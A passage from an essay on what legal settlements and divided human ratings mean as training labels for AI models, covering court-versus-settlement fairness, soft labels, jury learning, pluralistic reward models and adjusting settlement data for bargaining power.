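Courts also tend to produce a winner and a loser even when the facts are unclear. Menkel-Meadow borrows an argument from the legal scholar John Coons that a compromise can be more precise than a verdict in such cases. Suppose the plaintiff in each of 100 cases lost $100,000, and there is a 60 percent chance the defendant was at fault. If a court awards the full amount whenever fault is more likely than not, its awards will be right in about 60 cases and $100,000 too high in about 40. If it awards $60,000 every time, its awards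 will be $40,000 too low in about 60 cases and $60,000 too high in about 40.

The compromise avoids the largest errors, but its average error is $48,000, compared with $40,000 for the court. Which is fairer depends on how much worse a large error is than several small ones. In either case, the argument supports a payment of $60,000, which reflects doubt about the facts, but not one of $46,000, which also reflects who could afford a trial.

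A settlement does not have to be either a product of raw power or an even split. Menkel-Meadow doubts that one can often be both, since a party strong enough to win would have no reason to give up half. But the $46,000 looks like a compromise, because it lies between the two sides' limits, and it is still $9,000 less than an equal bargainer would get.

Menkel-Meadow's reply about trials is stronger. Private resources affect how well each side presents its case in court, so she finds it odd to regard trials as the more equal process. Fiss had conceded that wealth distorts judgments too, and that a judge's power to question witnesses or call new ones probably helps only a little. But he argued that courts at least try to resist inequality, while bargaining accepts it. Neither essay measures how well courts succeed. If they mostly fail, training a model on verdicts instead of settlements would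 reduce the influence of wealth less than Fiss's argument suggests.

If a developer kept only the settlements from routine cases, many would still be between unequal parties. The problems with settlements come from things like the parties' wealth, which the type of case does not reveal. For this reason, Fiss rejected a similar plan to settle car accident claims and send discrimination claims to trial.

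### What makes a compromise legitimate

The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Menkel-Meadow defends only settlements that people have really consented to. Consent is doubtful when a court pressures the parties, when lawyers make the decisions, or when one party cannot afford to wait for a trial. Fiss adds that the person who consents may have no right to speak for the others the deal will bind. These are reasons to ask who took part in a compromise, what each of them could refuse, and whether anyone represented the other people it affects.

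A large asbestos settlement from the 1990s, *Georgine v. Amchem Products*, shows how hard these conditions can be to meet. Twenty producers negotiated in private with lawyers for people who had worked with asbestos but had not yet sued. Many of these people were not ill. They could opt out, but someone who feels healthy has little reason to study a legal notice. Menkel-Meadow asks how anyone could measure the consent of a person who may not know they are injured.

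Critics also questioned whether the lawyers fairly represented future claimants, alleging that they had obtained better terms in a separate deal for existing clients with the same condition. In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled that the case should not have gone ahead as a single class action. People who were already ill wanted generous payments at once, while those who might fall ill later needed a fund that would keep its value.

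Menkel-Meadow points out that without the settlement, claimants would have waited years, and some would have died without receiving anything. A deal can be better than the available alternatives and still be a poor standard for what people are owed.

A trial judge had approved the settlement, but approval is weaker evidence than it sounds. Fiss notes that a judge reviewing a class settlement compares it with the judgment a trial might have produced. Both sides now want the judge to believe that the settlement matches this hypothetical judgment. Labeling such payments "court-approved" in a dataset would make them look more reliable than they are.

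As a public compromise, the InstructGPT labels fail on all three counts. The contractors were chosen partly for their agreement with OpenAI's researchers, and they could prefer either answer but could not reject the instructions. Nobody represented the millions of people who would later use models trained this way.

However, OpenAI's researchers did not present them as one. Coyne quotes them as saying "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". A company does not need a public mandate to decide how polite its product should be, and Coyne accepts that developers have a legitimate interest in how their models talk to users. That interest is a weaker justification when a chatbot answers millions of people's questions about immigration or abortion.

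The labels would also be harder to defend if the company described them as the public's preferences. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer keeps control of the labels but appears to share the blame for them. The measured gaps in how well reward models match different groups do not settle this issue, because a model could match every group equally well even if its raters had no right to decide for anyone.

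### From the parties to everyone else

Suppose a settlement meets every condition. Two well-informed parties with good lawyers agree on $55,000, and nobody else is affected. The settlement is fair partly because both parties accepted it. The next person with the same injury hasn't accepted that amount, so a model's offer of $55,000 to them would not necessarily be fair.

Menkel-Meadow's best arguments for settlement weaken this inference. If people settle on terms that suit their own needs, those terms may not suit anyone else. A claimant might accept $40,000 and an apology when the going rate without an apology was $55,000. If the file records only the money, a model trained on it could offer the next claimant $40,000 and no apology.

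A court's judgment is easier to apply to other people than a settlement is. Fiss explains that the judgment's authority comes from the law rather than from what the parties said or wanted. When the judge gives reasons, a later claimant can also check whether they apply to the new case, which isn't possible with only a settlement amount.

The next claimant might not have agreed to the same terms. The claimant in the earlier example whose lawyer paid the trial costs should have refused anything below $60,000. And if a claimant who is behind on the rent would accept $46,000, the forecast is correct, but the amount may still be unfair.

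Menkel-Meadow notes that lawyers use published reports of settlements to guide their own demands and offers. They treat the reports as forecasts, and their clients can still say no. An insurer could use a model in the same way, by treating its prediction as an opening offer and telling the claimant where it came from. If the claimant then agreed freely, the new agreement would justify the payment. This works only if the claimant can realistically refuse, for example because an independent hearing is cheap and quick.

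Reward models are similarly used to extrapolate from the choices of a few raters to answers for millions of users. A representative sample of raters helps indicate what users would probably prefer, but it is not evidence that users in the minority have agreed to let the majority decide for them.

Some compromises rightly apply to people who never agreed to them. Many American states have workers' compensation laws that set a fixed number of weeks' pay for the loss of a finger. Those numbers are political compromises, but a legislature has the authority to bind people who had no part in the bargaining. A model used to inform injured workers of what the law provides should learn the numbers exactly, with labels taken from the legal schedule rather than from earlier workers' settlements.

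## Training methods that keep the parties and the disagreement visible

It matters who disagreed about a label and how they reached an answer, unless a rule such as the legal schedule binds everyone. Training methods differ in how much of this information they can use. Soft labels need only the vote counts, while models of individual raters also need a record of who cast each vote. Adjusting for bargaining power requires trial costs and a record of the bargaining, and may still fail.

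### Soft labels

A model can learn the full split of the raters' votes (a soft label) instead of only the majority's answer. This does not seem to reduce accuracy. On two of the three datasets that Singh and colleagues used, models trained on soft labels and on majority labels picked the most common answer equally often. On the third, where 100 people had judged each pair of sentences, soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8 to 55.3 percent. They also made the model less certain about pairs that divided the raters, though the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' rose only from 0.13 to 0.28.

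Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested whether a model has to train on the vote percentages themselves. They kept the distribution of votes for each image fixed and trained some models on the percentages and others on a single label per image, redrawn from the votes before each pass through the data. An image with a 60–40 split therefore had its more popular label in about 60 percent of the passes. The two methods did equally well when all the votes were available. Their average penalty, measured against the raters' full split, was 0.51, compared with 0.73 for majority labels. When the researchers shuffled the vote distributions among the images, accuracy fell to 12 percent, close to guessing among ten categories.

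With only five votes per image, the sampled labels did slightly better than the percentages (0.56 against 0.59), perhaps because five votes give an unreliable estimate of the split. The researchers ran each comparison only five times, too few for any single difference to remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Soft labels do not always help. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, trained models to recognise 28 emotions in Reddit comments, using three to five raters per comment. Three standard methods were slightly further from the raters' split with soft labels (0.528 to 0.538, where 0 is a perfect match) than with majority labels (0.516 to 0.524). Their own method, which averages the predictions of many versions of the model, came closer than any of these with either kind of label. The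 recorded split may be too rough to be a useful training target when there are so many emotions and so few raters.

A study of political tweets has a more encouraging headline result, but the evidence for it is weak. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, trained models to find arguments with an unstated part. For example, a tweet that calls for jailing someone over a vaccine mandate leaves out the premise that the mandate was wrong. On 149 test tweets, soft labels raised the share of these arguments that the model found from 0.608 to 0.706. The test set contained only about 50 such arguments, so the gain is about five tweets. In cross-validation on the other 1,333 tweets, the share fell from 0.671 to 0.648, although the model's overall score improved slightly.

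Pastor and Oostdijk changed the loss function as well as the labels, and they call the results preliminary. They produced their soft labels with the Dawid–Skene algorithm instead of using raw vote shares. Because that algorithm assumes each item has one true answer, it could have nearly erased the judgments of a minority like D and E, the raters who recognised the coded insults, before training began.

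The earlier finding by Ali and colleagues, that keeping every rating made a language model less toxic, needs a similar qualification. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, but averaging the ratings reduced it almost as much, by 0.229. Majority vote reduced it by 0.158. An average hides who disagreed, so the experiment is better evidence for preserving the strength of people's opinions than for keeping each person's ratings separate. Training only on unanimous ratings reduced toxicity by just 0.039, but raters disagreed about roughly 85 percent of the items, so that model had far fewer examples to learn from.

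Even if a model correctly predicts that 40 percent of raters would object to a comment, the website's operators still have to choose what level of objection is enough to remove it. The percentage also does not show whether those raters are the people the comment insults.

### Choosing a jury

A developer can model each rater separately to find out who objects. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) did this with 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. Its system works rather like a film recommendation service, using information about the text, the individual rater and the groups the rater belongs to to predict how that rater would score a new comment.

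The user then fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve. For each seat, the user names a rater or lists characteristics, such as a Black woman or a political conservative. The system randomly picks raters who fit, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result, along with how much the juries varied. It can also search for the smallest change in the seats that would reverse the verdict.

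Changing one jury seat can decide whether a comment is removed. The earlier comment, which A, B and C scored 1 and D and E scored 4, is on a website that removes anything with an average of 2 or more. A jury of nine people like A and three like D gives an average of 1.75, so the comment stays. If the user replaces one of the people like A with someone like D, the average rises to 2 and the comment is removed.

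In a trial with moderators of online communities, the 16 juries that the researchers could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset's own pool of raters. These juries changed the 14 percent of decisions mentioned earlier, but the comparison was with a standard classifier, so some of the difference could come from changing the model rather than the jury. The moderators decided whose opinions counted, and neither the raters nor the people who wrote the comments had a say.

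A seat reserved for "a Black woman" could also encourage the assumption that Black women share one opinion. To see how much the system relied on such assumptions, Gordon and colleagues trained a version that was given each rater's groups but not the rater's identity. Its predictions of individual scores were off by an average of 0.81 points, compared with 0.61 for the full system and 0.90 for a standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for everyone. Group membership alone therefore accounted for less than a third of the full system's improvement over the standard classifier.

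The full system's errors were also more even across groups. The standard classifier's average error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, while the full system's was 0.65 and 0.62. But when the system has few ratings from someone, it still relies on ratings from similar people, and the researchers warn that it can do this too much. Their test data included only 54 conservative Hispanic men, for example, so the predictions for a juror from that group might mostly reflect the opinions of other conservatives.

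### How well can models predict individual raters?

The 2025 Learning with Disagreements shared task, a public competition, compared several approaches on the same data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 15 teams. The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one statement follows from another. Teams could predict the share of raters who chose each answer, the answer each rater gave, or both.

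The three best teams predicted individual answers first and then added them up to get the shares. Examples of a rater's past answers helped systems built on large language models a great deal, while demographic information hardly helped them. One team's smaller model did improve when given raters' nationality and ethnicity, so demographics may be more useful when a model can learn less from past answers.

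Predicting individuals' answers was still hard. A baseline that always gave the most common label came fifth out of eleven entries on that task, though its rank was probably helped by a rule that scored teams as random guessers on any dataset they skipped. On the irony data, only the winning team did significantly better than the baseline, getting 28.9 percent of answers wrong compared with the baseline's 31.6 percent.

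The competition also tested only raters whose earlier answers were in the training data. A social network would need to predict the reactions of millions of users who have never rated anything, and it may know little about them except their demographics.

### Reward models for more than one group

Datasets for reward models often contain only one person's choice for each pair of answers, so there is no split to learn. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) used artificial votes instead, asking a language model to choose between each pair ten times. They turned the result into a margin, the extra amount by which training pushes the reward model to score the human's chosen answer above the other. A 5–5 split gives a margin of 0, an 8–2 split gives 0.6 and a 10–0 split gives 1.

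They tested the method on 150 pairs, for which three people had estimated how the public would divide. On questions with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. However, the disagreement is simulated, and the formula is flawed because the margin depends only on how lopsided the artificial votes are, not on which answer they favour. If all ten artificial voters reject the human's choice, the margin is still 1, so training pushes harder towards the answer they rejected.

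Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in the paper that proved the Borda result, gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The probability that a rater prefers a to b is then

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability under a bell curve. The method needs no information about the raters. If people disagree about an answer for reasons the model cannot see, the model can fit their choices by giving that answer a larger σ.

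This can reveal that a dataset mixes different standards. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves. The share was 0.89 for comparisons about helpfulness and 0.77 for those about harmlessness, but only 0.53 when they combined the two. A low share is a reason to inspect the data more closely, though it doesn't show who disagrees, and careless rating could probably lower it too.

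A developer can also use the spread to choose more cautiously, by comparing answers at a low percentile of their scores instead of at the mean. In one version of the model, choosing by the 1st percentile cut the share of jailbreak prompts on which the harmful answer scored higher from 32.1 to 13.4 percent, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. The result of a comparison can depend on the percentile. Suppose answer A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while B has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. B scores higher at the 1st percentile (1.03 against −0.33), but A scores higher at the 40th (1.75 against 1.45). The ratings do not determine which percentile to use, so the developer decides how much a strong objection counts.

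*LoRe* (2025) models each person's preferences separately instead. It learns a few scoring functions that all users share and gives each user a weight for each function. For example, if one function scored brevity and the other warmth, a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would score an answer at 0.8 times its brevity score plus 0.2 times its warmth score. Learned functions may not have such simple meanings. For a new user, the method estimates only the weights, which should take only a few comparisons.

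The accuracy first reported for this method was much too high. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the published code stored chosen answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore tell them apart by punctuation alone. Once they fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, no better than the reward model the method started from.

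Eldagla and colleagues then built a version that splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. On two real datasets, the personal part made no reliable difference. In one, 200 users had made a median of 225 comparisons each, and removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For new users with only five comparisons, predictions were about one point worse with personal weights than with the shared weights.

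The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. With artificial users who often wanted opposite things, personal scores were right 91 percent of the time and a single shared score 52 percent. Real users may differ less, or in ways this kind of model cannot represent. The researchers do not conclude that individual preferences are absent. Still, anyone who offers a personalised reward model should first check that it beats one shared score.

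Accurate personal scores would still have to be combined whenever a chatbot must give everyone the same answer. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026), a jury of personal reward models ranks several possible answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. As society's values change, the developer estimates weights for new raters without changing the shared scoring functions.

Freedman tried this with simulated people who had moral outlooks from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and found that both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could substantially change the outcome. The earlier example of five people ranking colours shows the effect of the voting rule. Red wins under the Borda count, but blue wins under instant-runoff voting, Freedman's main choice, because three of the five put blue first.

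Another option, used in the 2024 method MaxMin-RLHF, is to protect the worst-off group by picking the answer whose lowest value to any group is highest. Suppose 80 percent of users value answer A at 0.9 and B at 0.5, while the other 20 percent value A at 0.2 and B at 0.3. A is better on average (0.76 against 0.46), but the rule selects B because its lowest value is 0.3, compared with 0.2 for A.

That result depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Suppose half of the smaller group are younger people, who value B at 0.5, and half are older people, who value it at 0.1. Both halves value A at 0.2. If the developer treats them as separate groups, B's lowest value drops to 0.1 and the rule picks A.

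The rule also needs a common scale for the groups. In the Bradley–Terry formula, only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 1 to all of one group's scores would leave every predicted choice unchanged but could change which group looks worst off. Comparisons alone cannot determine each group's zero point, so someone has to choose it.

### Adjusting a settlement for bargaining power

A settlement file has no votes, but it could keep the offers, the claimant's legal representation and the forum (a court, an arbitrator or direct talks with an adjuster) as separate fields. Offers help narrow down what each side would have accepted. A claimant who settled for $46,000 had a minimum no higher than that. A refused offer of $42,000 is weaker evidence that the minimum was above $42,000, because the claimant may have been holding out for more. The forum matters because it affects the cost of refusing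 to settle.

The simplest adjustment is to value every claim as if the claimant had a lawyer. A developer can do this if the model takes the representation field as an input. In the earlier example, such a model predicts $46,000 for claimants without lawyers and $55,000 for those with them. The adjustment works if a lawyer changes only the bargaining weight. If lawyers also turn down weak claims, the adjusted model will overvalue those claims.

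A more ambitious approach is to estimate the weight itself. The settlement formula can be rewritten as

S = pJ − (1 − w)c_p + w c_d,

where pJ is the expected award and w the claimant's bargaining weight. With the earlier trial costs (c_p = $20,000 and c_d = $10,000), any combination with pJ = 66,000 − 30,000w gives $46,000, so the developer needs one more fact to separate the two.

A chance change in trial costs could reveal the weight w. According to the formula, if a claimant's trial costs fall, the settlement rises by 1 − w times the saving. Suppose a court holds a lottery among claimants without lawyers and saves the winners $5,000 in trial costs. If their settlements rise by an average of $4,000, then 1 − w = 0.8, so w is 0.2 and the expected award is $60,000. A change in the law can work in a similar way. The bad-faith reforms raised what insurers could lose at trial, and settlements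 should have risen by w times that increase, so w could be estimated if the increase could be measured.

The developer can now predict what the claim would settle for with equal bargaining power, by setting w to 0.5:

60,000 − 0.5 × 20,000 + 0.5 × 10,000 = $55,000.

Predicting $55,000 for everyone would look worse on an ordinary test, which compares predictions with actual settlements. If half the claimants have lawyers, its typical error is $6,364, while a model that takes into account whether each claimant has a lawyer has an error of zero. Measured against the average court award, however, the typical error is $5,000 for the $55,000 prediction and $10,512 for the other model.

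Settlement data cannot be used to test the assumption that the lottery changed only the cost of a trial. A claimant who can more easily afford a trial may also bargain more boldly. The table shows two situations that would produce the same records.

| | Only the trial cost changes | The bargaining weight also changes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected award | $60,000 | $54,000 |
| Weight without the saving | 0.20 | 0.40 |
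| Weight with the saving | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Settlement without the saving | $46,000 | $46,000 |
| Settlement with the saving | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Settlement at equal weight | $55,000 | $49,000 |

A rise of only 0.04 in the bargaining weight changes the adjusted figure by $6,000. More settlements would not help, because the amounts are the same in both cases. A lottery also cannot ensure that the money affects settlements in only one way.

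The calculation also assumes that the bargaining formula is right and that the developer knows both sides' trial costs. An insurer knows its own costs but may have to guess the claimant's. None of the experiments with raters and reward models tests this kind of adjustment, so it remains a proposal.

Equal weight is also a choice. Someone who thinks the expense of a trial should not reduce what a claimant receives might prefer the expected award of $60,000. Whichever figure the developer chooses, it would be sensible to publish the weight with it and keep the unadjusted $46,000 forecast for people who need to know what the insurer will probably pay.

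### What a dataset should record

Most of these methods are impossible if the dataset's makers kept only the final answer. The shared task's datasets are a good example for rating projects to follow, since they list every rater's answer to each item with an anonymous identifier for the rater, as well as the majority label and the soft label. Other kinds of compromise need different records.

| How the label arose | What to record |
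|---|---|
| Bargaining | Demands and offers with dates, representation and fee arrangement, estimated trial costs, terms other than money |
| Arbitration | Each side's last offer, whether the arbitrator could choose a figure in between, who chose the arbitrator, each side's earlier cases before the same arbitrator |
| Combining raters | Each person's answer before and after any discussion, the aggregation rule, the instructions, any penalty for disagreeing |
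| An institution's rule | The version of the rule, who wrote it, any appeal and its result |

The makers should also say which cases are missing and why. For example, if a project dropped raters who often disagreed with the others, even a complete list of the remaining answers would make opinion look more uniform than it was.

Privacy is a serious obstacle to these methods. A person's age, gender, nationality and education can be enough to identify them, especially in a small group. Two of the shared task's datasets had four raters each and recorded all four characteristics, so a colleague could probably work out who gave which answers. The organisers put these details in a separate file, which would make it easier to restrict access to them, but they made all the datasets public.

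Jury learning also raises a problem of consent. Its interface shows the user a juror's background and past ratings, and it predicts the juror's opinion of comments the juror has never seen. People who agreed to rate some comments for a small payment may not have expected strangers to consult a model of their political views.

The parties to a settlement have often promised to keep the amount secret. A lawyer's advice to a client is usually confidential too, so the file may show that a claimant had a lawyer but not why the claimant accepted the offer. An insurer may be reluctant to write down how much its bargaining position saved it, since a later claimant's lawyer could use that number against it. If the secret settlements tend to be the large ones, leaving them out would make typical payments look too low.

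Publishing rounded amounts would protect some of this information, but it can remove the effect that researchers want to study. If a dataset reported settlements in bands of $20,000, $46,000 and $55,000 would both appear as "$40,000 to $60,000", hiding the difference a lawyer made. The insurer could instead keep the exact files, let a regulator or outside researchers analyse them on its premises, and have them publish only the averages. That would preserve the detail, but, as at Allstate, the researchers would need to check how the insurer selected the claims.
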